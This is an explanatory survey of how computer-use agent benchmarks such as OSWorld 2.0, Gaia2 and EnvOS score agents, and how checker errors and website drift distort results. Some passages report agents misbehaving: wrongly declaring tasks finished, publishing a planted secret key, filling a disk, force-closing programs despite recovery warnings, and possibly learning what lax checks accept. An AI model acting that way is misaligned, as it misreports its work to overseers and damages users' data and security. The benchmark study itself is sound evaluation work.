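GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared the task finished in 90 of 108 attempts, and its step budget substantially limited it in only one. GPT-5.5 itself classified the attempts from reports on them, and people then verified the classifications. Every model XLANG Lab analysed spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from errors and repairing them.

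A full workspace also contains things an agent can damage, so it can reveal side effects that a nearly empty test machine would not. In one task, the designers planted a fake access key in a project that the agent had to publish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received full marks for the visible work but also published the key. In another task, an agent saw that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. The team reports such side effects separately from the main score.

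### Gaia2: a clock that runs while the agent thinks

OSWorld 2.0 adds events to a few tasks, while *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole test around them. The agent uses 101 tools in 12 simulated phone apps and has no screen to operate. Of the 1,120 scenarios, 800 are original and 320 are harder versions of existing ones. An earlier paper, *ARE* (2025), describes the underlying platform, Agents Research Environments, and how its apps can be replaced with other AI agents that the main agent must instruct.

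Gaia2 has ten "universes", each containing one person's digital life. A language model writes the contacts first, then messages and emails between those contacts, and then the calendar, one week at a time. Each universe contains 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of text, excluding files. This takes less manual work than building the workspaces of OSWorld 2.0, but ARE does not check whether the time of a message fits the calendar, whether two people have the same relationship in every app, or whether a photo mentioned in a message exists.

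The history can still make a simple request difficult. In one scenario, the user wants a yoga session at 6 p.m. on six successive days and asks to be told about any conflicts. Because the calendar already contains events, the agent has to check each day before it adds a session. An empty calendar would test only whether the agent can create events.

ARE runs a simulated clock that advances while the model generates its reply, and scheduled events take place whether or not the agent is ready. If the agent has nothing to do, it can call a wait tool that moves the clock ahead to the next event. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The scoring program accepts timed actions like this from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late.

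Froger and colleagues also ran the timed scenarios with the clock stopped while the model was thinking. The models date from 2025 and are obsolete, but the comparison shows how much thinking time can affect the results.

| Model (2025) | Ordinary multi-step tasks (%) | Timed tasks (%) | Timed tasks, thinking time removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 5.2 | not given here |
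| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 2.3 | not given here |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 | 26.7 |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's results on ordinary tasks but worsened them on timed ones. With high reasoning, it could complete a third of the timed tasks, but too slowly to pass any of them. A test that pauses while the agent reasons would not show this effect. The score also depends on the speed of the company's servers, so repeating the test on a busy day could change it even if the model, the starting state and the schedule of events stayed the same.

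Another set of scenarios covers facts that change. In one, the agent arranges for the user to view a property with a friend, and the friend then suggests another time. The user's instruction mentions this possibility, and the agent is notified when the reply arrives, so it has less to discover than in the purchase-order task. GPT-5 with high reasoning still completed only 40.4% of these scenarios. Some of the failures may be unrelated to the change, because a run ends as soon as the agent fails one stage. An agent that makes a mistake in the original arrangement never sees the friend's reply, so its handling of the change would count as untested under the OSWorld 2.0 labels.

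Froger and colleagues ran the same 160 Gaia2 scenarios with and without random tool failures and irrelevant events, such as spam emails. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of the scenarios without these disturbances, 35.0% at a low level, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at a high level. The disturbances clearly lowered the completion rate at the high level, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool failures from that of the irrelevant events.

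### EnvOS: a change that nobody announces

A test with mid-task events can go wrong if an event doesn't happen, or happens before the agent has seen the original information. For instance, an agent that opened the manager's chat late would read the old rule and its correction together, which would make the task easier. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to rule out such problems before blaming the agent.

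Their main experiments concern stale information, facts that change after the agent has seen them. The software first shows the agent the original value. The agent's next relevant request triggers the change, which can happen only once. Before testing any model, the team runs scripted agents to confirm that the change occurs at the right moment and that the task remains solvable. They also feed the scoring program damaged records to test whether it detects the damage.

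In the first experiment, the agent books a clinic appointment and the location changes without an announcement. Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 such tasks under three conditions, and the original page remained available in all of them:

- With no extra information at the confirmation step, it succeeded in 0 of 16.
- With a reminder to verify the location and a link to the page, it succeeded in 2 of 16.
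- With the reminder, the link and the new location itself, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

The new location worked better than the reminder on all 13 tasks where their results differed. If the two were equally effective, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 4,000 experiments. With the reminder, the agent followed the link in only one of 16 attempts.

In the second experiment, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes before it works out the payment:

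$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible}, \text{current limit})$$

Suppose a customer with a $100 deductible claims $900, and the policy limit falls from $1,000 to $600. The correct payment is $600, but an agent using the old limit would approve $800. Claude Opus 5 looked up the policy again without help and succeeded in all 10 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10, but in 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. That improvement was statistically significant in its planned test, but not after correcting for all 12 tests in the paper.

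Claude Opus 5 therefore rechecked the source every time in one experiment and hardly ever in the other. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because the insurance task refers to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic task contains no such hint. The clinic failures also may not be entirely the agent's fault. A person who had just read the location might not check it again either, and a confirmation page that displayed it would prevent most of the errors, so the experiment measures the booking page as well as the agent.

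Kadu and colleagues tested only these two kinds of work, with one attempt per task and condition, and their agents used a simplified browser interface. They also found it difficult to validate their checker. When another AI agent prepared 39 damaged records, the checker caught 25 and accepted 12 as sound, while a simple check of the logs caught 4. The checker also rejected 3 of 16 undamaged records. The team disputes 19 of the verdicts that the agent expected. During development, they found 11 defects in their own software, 7 of which affected code that had already scored a model's attempt.

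## Scoring by the state the agent leaves behind

OSWorld's scoring programs check the state an agent leaves behind, not the steps it took. This method, called execution-based scoring, can reject good work or accept bad work, and recent audits give some idea of how often this happens.

### Fetching the evidence and judging it

OSWorld divides scoring between two functions. A getter collects evidence from the virtual machine or the internet, and an evaluator turns that evidence into a score.

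In one task that Xie and colleagues describe, the user wants to remove any cookies that Amazon has saved. Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser, for instance to recognise a returning visitor. The scoring has three steps:

1. The getter reads the cookies that remain in Chrome after the agent has finished.
2. The task file supplies a rule that names Amazon's domain.
3. The evaluator returns 1 if no remaining cookie comes from that domain, and 0 otherwise.

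The evaluator checks only which cookies remain, so the agent can delete cookies in Chrome's settings or edit Chrome's stored data with a command, even if the designers never thought of that method.

Getters have to work differently in each program, because each one stores its data in its own way.

| Program | Main evidence that the getter collects |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The saved document, spreadsheet or presentation |
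| Chrome | Data from the running browser, and sometimes a page's source code |
| Thunderbird | Files in the user's mail profile, or the text of an unsent email |
| VLC | The player's status, its settings file or a finished recording |
| VS Code | Edited files, settings, and reports from an extension that the researchers wrote |
| GIMP | The finished image or the program's settings files |

In the task with the unsent email, the user has drafted a reminder to people who haven't paid their tuition, and the agent must add their addresses without sending it. There is no finished file to inspect, so the getter reads the addresses from the accessibility tree of the open window.

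OSWorld has 134 evaluation functions. By Xie and colleagues' count, WebArena has five and WebShop has one. MiniWoB++ has 125, but its tasks take place on tiny practice pages. An OSWorld task can have more than one correct result. In a LibreOffice Writer task described in OSWorld's documentation, a document passes if it matches any of three references.

### Checks that are too strict or too lax

With execution-based scoring, designers don't have to predict every route an agent might take, but they still have to predict every acceptable final state. Epoch AI reviewed the OSWorld tasks and found that some could mark correct results as failures and others could mark incorrect results as successes.

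One check is too strict. The user asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The instruction gives no time of day, but the evaluator requires noon on both days, so an agent that chose 9 a.m. would fail.

Another evaluator is too lax. The user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit". The zoom level starts at 260%, and the evaluator accepts any lower value. An agent that zoomed out to 10%, where nobody could read the cells, would pass.

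Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, which it considers a common rate for AI benchmarks. One reviewer inspected every task and another rechecked a random sample. Besides faulty checks, they found wrong reference answers. In one task about the "medium price" in a table, the reference answer is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. Other instructions were too unclear to follow with confidence, such as one involving an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify. In another task, the user asks what to do about a website that opens whenever Chrome starts. An agent that took the question literally would give advice, but it has to change the setting to pass.

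The 10% figure depends partly on judgement. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on several slides, some of which contain groups of boxes. One reviewer thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous, but the other guessed the intended meaning correctly. The review was done when the best OSWorld score was almost 70%, and the OSWorld team has repeatedly revised tasks, so the current error rate may differ.

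### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues examined how often a recorded failure is a scoring error. They used public trajectories from five tests: OSWorld; WebArena; VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with visual tasks; WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which requires research on the live web.

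The team sampled only attempts with a score of zero and spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of software. It used eight of the 158 trajectories to refine its labelling instructions and analysed the other 150. Each received one of four labels:

- **Genuine failure:** the agent did not complete the task.
- **Rejected correct work:** the agent completed the task, but the scoring program failed it.
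- **Broken task:** a faulty instruction, outdated reference or defective environment prevented success.
- **Unclear:** the trajectory did not contain enough evidence.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 attempts from the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 attempts for which the models' labels differed on the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 for which they matched. For the remaining 46, the team used the models' shared label.

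| Test | Failures examined | Rejected correct work | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Of all the failure verdicts, 10.7% rejected correct work and 4.7% came from broken tasks.

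The broken tasks had different causes in each benchmark. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scoring program rejected its answer. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to find the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench's broken tasks resulted from changes on the live web, such as search engines blocking the agent.

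The samples are too small to rank the tests reliably. The interval for WebArena's error rate, calculated in the same way as the overall one, runs from about 10% to 42%, and even WorkArena's error rate could be as high as 14%.

The reviewers also disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong. On the 104 attempts that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet found errors in 7.7%, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each found errors in 13.5%, and the other group found errors in 20.2%. The confidence interval reflects only sampling error, not this disagreement, so the true uncertainty is larger.

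Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not detect undeserved passes. Other audits have shown that an agent can pass some benchmarks without doing the tasks. The 15.3% figure therefore can't show whether scores are too low overall.

Checks that reject correct work matter more as agents improve. If 5 tasks out of 100 have such checks, an agent that can do half of the tasks will record about 52 failures, two or three of them wrong. An agent that can do 95% of the tasks will record about 10 failures, roughly half of them wrong. The leading agents on OSWorld are now close to this level. Some of their remaining failures may be errors in the test, and further gains could come partly from agents learning what faulty checks accept.

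The audit also shows that a failing score alone gives little information about the agent. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "All results" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong control, caused only 17 failures. These diagnoses are less certain than the verdicts, because the two models agreed on them only moderately.

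### Checkpoints and audits in OSWorld 2.0

The scoring program in *OSWORLD 2.0* looks for all of a task's weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, in the final state, whereas ToolSandbox's milestones can also require events to occur in a certain order. If checkpoint $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the agent meets it and 0 otherwise, the partial score for a task is

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

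Binary completion requires every $c_i$ to be 1, but the partial score distinguishes an agent that almost finished from one that achieved nothing. The original OSWorld usually does not make this distinction.

Binary completion is sensitive to small scoring errors when a task has many checkpoints. Suppose that each task has 27 checkpoints, and each checkpoint independently rejects correct work 1% of the time. A perfect agent would have an average partial score of 99%, but the scoring would mark only $0.99^{27}$, or 76%, of its tasks as complete.

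XLANG Lab tried to remove scoring errors in both directions before releasing the test. A coding agent wrote tests for each scoring program, and two people independently completed each task. Several AI agents also attempted the tasks, which revealed solutions the designers hadn't expected.

In its audits, the team looked for lax checks that would let an agent earn credit without meeting the request. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the program checks only which places the route passes through, a driving route could also earn credit. The team also looked for overly strict checks that took points off good work for harmless differences in formatting. It then changed the checks, clarified the instructions or removed tasks it couldn't repair.

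Some problems probably remain. In the analysis that showed how often GPT-5.5 stopped too early, XLANG Lab also checked four models' attempts for signs that the scoring program had recorded a different state from the one the agent saw or was meant to produce. It found them in 31% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. These attempts were not necessarily scored wrongly, because the category is broad and includes expired sessions and missing files.

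### Checks for unintended changes

A program that checks only for the requested result can miss damage elsewhere. In the cookie task, the published rule covers only Amazon's cookies. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass, even though the user would have to log in again on many other sites.

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this problem. Agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, and a scoring program compares the apps' databases before and after the attempt. An agent fails if it makes changes that the task didn't call for, even if it does what the user asked. τ-bench can catch unwanted changes in a similar way because it checks the whole final database.

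A full comparison is harder on a desktop, where the operating system constantly updates logs and temporary files. Many of the differences would have nothing to do with the agent. OSWorld 2.0 instead has eight checks for specific kinds of damage and uses them on some of its tasks. They cover, for example, whether the agent:

- published a secret key or password
- damaged or deleted the user's documents
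- filled the disk
- left unsafe programs running
- weakened the computer's security settings

These checks, which do not affect the main score, can find only the damage that their designers anticipated.

Some risky behaviour leaves no sign in the final state. XLANG Lab examined 216 trajectories from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents had bypassed the visible interface in 72 of them. In 23 trajectories, the agent forced a program to close. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice this way and ignored warnings about recovering documents. The finished file would not show that the agent had put unsaved work at risk, so the trajectory is useful even when the score doesn't depend on it.

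### Repairing WebArena's checks

The five WebArena verdicts that Dong and colleagues judged wrong all came from comparing the agent's answer with a reference text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found similar weaknesses in WebArena's text matching. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and looser matching can accept an answer that contains the right text among wrong statements. In one task, the agent had to say how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and WebArena marked it correct.

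The same paper introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which helps developers find such errors. It distinguishes between two properties of a test:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** a pass means that the agent has completed the task, and a failure means that it hasn't.

OSWorld's battery task lacks task validity because the battery doesn't exist, so even a perfect agent can't read its charge. The car-rental and zoom tasks lack outcome validity.

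In 2025, Amine El Hattami and colleagues released WebArena Verified, a repaired version of WebArena. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), its tasks and reference answers have been audited, and its scoring programs always give the same verdict on the same evidence. If a task involves an answer, a program checks the agent's response; otherwise, it checks the requests that the browser sent to the website.

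Checking the browser's requests is more precise than searching a page for text, but it makes the score depend more on the route the agent takes. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that some of these programs could not score. The researchers wanted to compare agents that use a browser with agents that call a website's API directly, so they combined the corrected tasks with checks closer to WebArena's original ones. They also judged 42 of the 623 single-website tasks (7%) ambiguous, incomplete or impossible to complete reliably.

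Dong and colleagues recommend testing every scoring program on both good and bad work. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on several versions of the same websites, does this for written answers. For each of its 231 goals, the developers prepared three correct answers in different styles and three wrong answers that were nearly right. AI agents drafted and criticised the scoring rules, and the researchers reviewed the cases the agents flagged. The process exposed five wrong reference answers. Ordinary programs could score 229 of the goals, and the other two, which were subjective, needed a language model.

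### What model judges add

Some work is difficult to check with an ordinary program. Such a program can confirm, for example, that an email has the right recipient and mentions the right date, but it can't easily tell whether the tone is appropriate. A language model can judge the tone, recognise an answer phrased in an unfamiliar way or examine an edited image. It is also much faster than a person. Dong and colleagues cite work by Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues (2024) in which a judging agent cut evaluation time from 86 hours to about two.

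OSWorld 2.0 uses model judges for 11.53% of its total score and for no more than half of the score on any task. The judges answer specific yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark. To validate them, XLANG Lab prepared three states from each of 20 tasks and compared the judges' decisions with people's.

| Judge | Decisions that matched people's (%) | Match weighted by effect on score (%) |
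|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning effort | 93.0 | 94.2 |

The most accurate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scores the published results. It is wrong on about 1.4% of the part it judges, which makes up 11.53% of the total score. If its error rate is the same on new work, its mistakes should change the average partial score by less than 0.2 points, though a single mistake can still prevent a task from counting as complete. Some other judges were stricter than people, and judgements about text were generally more reliable than those about images.

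Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both the judge and one of the models that OSWorld 2.0 tests, so it may favor its own work. Dong and colleagues list this bias, along with a preference for longer answers, among those that developers should check for. Yes-or-no questions about concrete features leave less room for these biases, but XLANG Lab does not report whether the judge was equally accurate on each agent's work.

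Changing the judge can also change a score, so researchers who compare scores need to know which judge was used. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge some answers in the original WebArena. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more tedious tasks scored the same way, used GPT-4o. For its WebArena results, *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. Voting reduces random errors, but five copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

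A judge also needs the right evidence. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the trajectories, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 then found 8 cases where correct work had been rejected, down from 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6, down from 10.

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right. On the 104 attempts that people also reviewed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet gave the same verdict about 89% of the time, but they agreed with the groups of people only 76% to 82% of the time. The people agreed with each other in 86% of cases. These 104 attempts included every one on which the models disagreed, so agreement should be higher on ordinary attempts. Even so, a developer who tested one model judge only against another would have overestimated how closely it matched human judgement.

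## Changing websites and software, and what they do to reproducibility

A scoring program that was correct at release can be wrong a year later because the websites and programs it inspects have changed. Environment drift is any change in websites, software or data that alters a task after its release. The original OSWorld was vulnerable to drift because its virtual machines had internet access and some of its tasks used real websites. By July 2025, 15 months after the release, XLANG Lab had collected about 300 reports of problems from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI.

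About ten people spent two months checking the reports and repairing the tasks, and the lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified. The team had already spent more than 400 hours on checks before the first release and hundreds more on maintenance. The team concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had expected.

### What broke

Some of the 300 problems, such as ambiguous instructions, had been there from the start. Others arose because something outside the task files changed, or differed between users.

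| Cause | Examples | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned sites | Apple changed the addresses of its product comparison pages; Speedtest.net removed an option to export results | New code for reading pages; checks on a page's address instead of its layout |
| Blocked robots | Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs; NBA.com restricted access by region | Connections through a proxy, a fixed network address, or a similar site that allows access |
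| Expired dates | Reservations were no longer available for the place or period in the task | Booking periods of at least eight months instead of four; new destinations |
| Slow loading | Setup scripts typed into documents that had not opened yet | Scripts that wait for the file to open; longer or shorter pauses for each type of machine |
| Unavailable task files | Google Drive blocked all downloads when too many people requested them | A move to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI data and models |

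These causes harm reproducibility in different ways. When Apple changed its web addresses, the task of comparing two phones was still possible, and only the check needed repair. When Speedtest.net removed its export option, an agent could no longer do what the instruction described. A block on bots may affect one team and not another, depending on where their machines connect to the internet.

Small website redesigns can break a scoring check without noticeably affecting users. Epoch AI describes a task in which the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor for the coming weekend. The scoring script locates each piece of information by its exact position in the page's code, much like "the third box in the second column". If TripAdvisor adds a banner above that box, the third box becomes the fourth, and the script reads the wrong one and could fail an agent that found the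 right hotel.

### A cursor on the wrong line

The slow-loading problem is harder to spot because no website has to change. In the task that asks for an image at the position of the cursor, the original setup script was supposed to place the cursor on the ninth line, as follows:

1. The script sent a command to open the document in LibreOffice Writer and continued without waiting.
2. It pressed the down arrow eight times, with a hundredth of a second between presses, to move from the first line to the ninth.

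The key presses take about a tenth of a second. If Writer is still loading, they don't reach the document, and the cursor stays on the first line. The agent sees a normal-looking document, and if it follows the instruction, it puts the image on the first line. A scoring program that checks for the image on the ninth line then fails the agent. This looks like a real mistake by the agent, but the same agent could pass on a faster computer.

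XLANG Lab changed the command so that the script waits until the file is open. It also adjusted the pauses between setup steps for the types of cloud machine it uses. A pause that suits one machine may still be too short on another, so the hardware can still affect the results.

### Scores that depend on the computer

XLANG Lab found that scores could correlate with the performance of the computer running the test, which it calls seemingly absurd. At first, users downloaded the virtual machine and ran it on their own computers with VMware, a commercial program. In 2024, the lab added a version that could run 8 or 16 virtual machines on one server, but the server's speed still limited them.

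For OSWorld-Verified, the lab moved to a commercial cloud service, as Windows Agent Arena had, and chose Amazon's. This setup can run up to 50 environments at once, which shortens a full test from more than ten hours to minutes. More important for reproducibility, any team can rent the same type of machine and start it from the same stored image.

On a new cloud machine, LibreOffice could take a minute to open because the machine fetched parts of its disk only when a program first needed them. The team reduced the disk image from 50 to 25 gigabytes and adjusted the disk's speed.

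An agent's score can depend on how quickly it responds as well as on changes to the setup over time. Froger and colleagues' Gaia2 results showed that thinking time alone can decide whether a model passes a timed task, and part of that delay depends on how busy the model provider's servers are.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a way to remove this variation when comparing the speed of groups of agents. Anthropic calculates the time from the number of tokens the model reads and writes, using fixed rates $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$, and measures only the time that tools take to run:

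$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{tokens read}}{r_{\text{in}}} + \frac{\text{tokens written}}{r_{\text{out}}} + \text{tool time}$$

At fixed rates of 10,000 tokens read and 50 written per second, an agent that reads 200,000 tokens, writes 6,000 and spends 40 seconds on tools has a calculated time of 20 + 120 + 40 = 180 seconds, however busy the servers were. A timed test could advance its clock by this calculated time. The score would be easier to reproduce, but it would no longer reflect how quickly the service responds to its customers.

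### Why repairs make old scores hard to use

Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab changed a further 10% of the task instructions after the July 2025 revision, and that about 10% of the tasks still relied on live data from the internet. Epoch AI welcomes the corrections but considers such continual revision highly unusual for a benchmark of this kind, and says it makes comparisons over time less meaningful.

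XLANG Lab tried to preserve continuity by changing mainly the scoring programs and rewriting instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI reports that the July update changed most instructions. The accounts may differ partly because small clarifications, such as specifying a file format or folder name, also count as changes. Changing a scoring program can alter a result as much as changing an instruction.

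Part of any rise in OSWorld scores since 2024 could come from repairs to broken tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 10 of which are broken. Agent A completes 60 of the 90 working tasks and scores 60%. The developers then repair the other ten, and a year later agent B completes 65 of the 100 tasks. Agent B's score is five points higher, but agent A would probably have scored about 67% on the repaired test, since it completed two thirds of the working tasks. Repairs can also lower scores if they tighten a check that used to accept bad work.

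Leaving the errors in place does not solve the problem, because the invalid tasks still count toward the score. An unrepaired test also changes over time, because the websites it uses change. The agent that scored 60% this year might score 57% next year, even if neither the agent nor the task files change.

The most reliable remedy is to rerun the older agents on the repaired test. XLANG Lab did this for several agents in 2025, but it costs money, and companies eventually withdraw old models. Models used as judges can be withdrawn too. DRACO, a test of research reports, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, but that model is no longer available. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead and warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with the originals. DRACO's developers had found that changing the judge could shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stayed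 the same.

### Running copies of websites

Designers can avoid much of the drift by running the websites themselves. WebArena did this with four main kinds of site, and OSWorld 2.0 does it with 31. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, XLANG Lab gives three reasons for not using live sites: they change their layout, block automated visitors and contain histories that nobody can reproduce.

The last reason matters most for long tasks such as the reimbursement claim. A real bank would not let testers invent past charges, and a real expense system would keep the claim after the attempt. On a self-hosted site, a script can restore everything for the next agent. Because the designers control the sites, they can also deliver a new email while the agent is working. Self-hosting therefore makes the user's history and the events during the task more realistic, even though the websites are imitations.

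In a September 2026 talk on *OSWORLD 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan of XLANG Lab said the team had released the code for all 31 sites. Other researchers can therefore repeat the tests on the same sites or build new tasks on them. The old version of a live site usually disappears when the owner replaces it.

The main drawback of self-hosted sites is that they leave out obstacles a deployed agent will encounter, such as redesigned menus, login checks and pages that fail to load. An agent that can't recover from these could still do well on the self-hosted sites. A copy may also lack functions that its builders didn't expect anyone to use, so some ways of completing a task that would work on the real site aren't available. The copy also becomes less realistic every year, because the original changes and the copy doesn't. TimeWarp provides multiple versions of each site, so researchers can at least test how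 agents cope with a redesign without waiting for one.

Even with self-hosting, agents in OSWorld 2.0 can browse the open web. Some tasks depend on it, so the benchmark has a separate offline subset.

### Saving responses

Developers of tests that use tools instead of screens can save a service's responses and return them when an agent makes the same request. StableToolBench, a 2024 revision of ToolEval's test, does this with a substitute server. If a service no longer works and the server has no saved response, a language model generates a simulated one. This keeps the test usable after a service closes, but the agent may receive old information or an invented answer.

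Saved responses work best for stateless tools, such as a currency converter. They don't suit a request to list today's reminders, because the answer should change once the agent adds one. If the server matches only the text of the request, it will return the old list, and an agent that checks its own work will conclude that the reminder is missing. A stateful service needs a working database, as in ToolSandbox.

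ToolSandbox's weather and share-price searches still rely on outside services. If one of those services changed or closed, an agent that made the right call would fail. Because these tools only look things up, saved responses would work well for them.

The date causes a similar problem. In Hwang and colleagues' Christmas example, the right answer was 108 days, but a day later it would have been 107. The scoring program therefore has to take the date of the attempt into account instead of checking for a fixed answer.

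A test can instead fix the date. AndroidWorld, which uses simulated phones, does this, and the prompt in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) told the agent that it was October 15, 2023 and to ignore any other date. This only works if the rest of the environment is consistent with that date. If an agent believed it was 2023 and then received today's forecast from a live weather service, a careful one might reasonably stop to investigate the contradiction.

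### Excluding tasks, dating releases and testing together

The simplest way to avoid drift is to leave out the tasks that need the internet. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, does this by default in its version of OSWorld. This makes the results easier to repeat, but they don't measure how an agent handles the live web. They also can't be compared directly with results on the full test, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder on average.

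A dated release gives a permanent name to one set of instructions, starting files and scoring programs, so that two teams can confirm they used the same set. This doesn't make the tasks less realistic. But a release can't hold constant anything outside that set, so two agents that attempt it six months apart may still face different versions of a live website.

Central evaluation also controls the machines and the software around the agent. XLANG Lab argues that it improves incentives too. When every team runs its own copy of the benchmark, a team that finds a broken task gains little by reporting it and can just repair its own copy. Some teams changed tasks to get higher scores. On a shared platform, a repair applies to everyone. However, developers have to hand over their agent or its trajectories, and runs from a single location will miss regional differences, such as those on NBA.com.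 Central evaluation also can't prevent live sites from changing between one agent's run and the next.

Testing several agents on the same day deals with that last problem, which has affected WebVoyager, a test on live websites. Some of its original 643 tasks became impossible because they involved flights on a date in February 2024 or a phone that the shop no longer sold. For its own results, Google DeepMind moved the dates into the future and removed the tasks that were still impossible, which left 559. Other developers ran the test at other times and removed different tasks, so the company considers self-reported scores hard to compare.

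Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, tested models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the same tasks and websites on the same day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists two WebVoyager scores for its model, 88.9% and, as measured by Browserbase, 79.9%. Differences in the tasks, the dates and the software around the model could all have contributed to the nine-point gap. Browserbase's results are the better basis for ranking the three companies' models, but adding a model released a month later would require retesting them all.

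### OSWorld 2.0 scores since its launch

OSWorld 2.0 has self-hosted sites, dated releases and an official leaderboard, yet its scores were hard to compare within months of its launch. Steel.dev distinguishes the June 24, 2026 release from the August 8 release because they differ in both tasks and grading. Developers have also used different subsets, harnesses and ways of choosing which result to report. The table shows some of the scores they have published for their own systems.

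| System | Partial score (%) | Binary completion (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | August release with later fixes, some of them Anthropic's own; average of five runs |
| Simular Sai | 73.0 | 28.3 | Simular's own agent software |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | not given | August release, offline subset; best result at any level of reasoning effort |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | not given | August release, offline subset; best of three runs |
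| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9 | 32.0 | August release; Meta's own harness |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 52.3 | 19.4 | Release not stated |

How agents rank depends on the measure. Simular's agent earned more partial credit than Muse Spark 1.3 but finished fewer tasks. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, reporting the best of three runs also gives a higher score than averaging them.

Claude Opus 5 gives a clearer idea of how much the conditions matter, because several teams have published scores for it.

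| Source of the Claude Opus 5 score | Partial score (%) | Binary completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the model's launch, on an earlier release | 70.6 | not given |
| Anthropic, September 2026, on the August release with fixes | 75.4 | 39.6 |
| OpenAI's comparison, on the August release's offline subset | 70.2 | not given |
| Official leaderboard, higher entry | 77.7 | 44.3 |
| Official leaderboard, lower entry | 68.3 | 31.4 |

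The partial scores for this one model range from 68.3% to 77.7%, a wider spread than the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 in the previous table. A reader who compared developers' scores from different sources could rank almost any leading model first.

The two leaderboard entries are especially puzzling because in early December 2026 both had the same label, with maximum effort and several actions per step, but their completion rates were 44.33% and 31.43%. The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the test, also listed Claude Opus 5 twice at each of the four lower effort levels and had no column for the release. The simplest explanation would be that the paired entries come from different releases. The number of tasks may also differ, because neither rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but averaging over several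 runs could also produce such rates.

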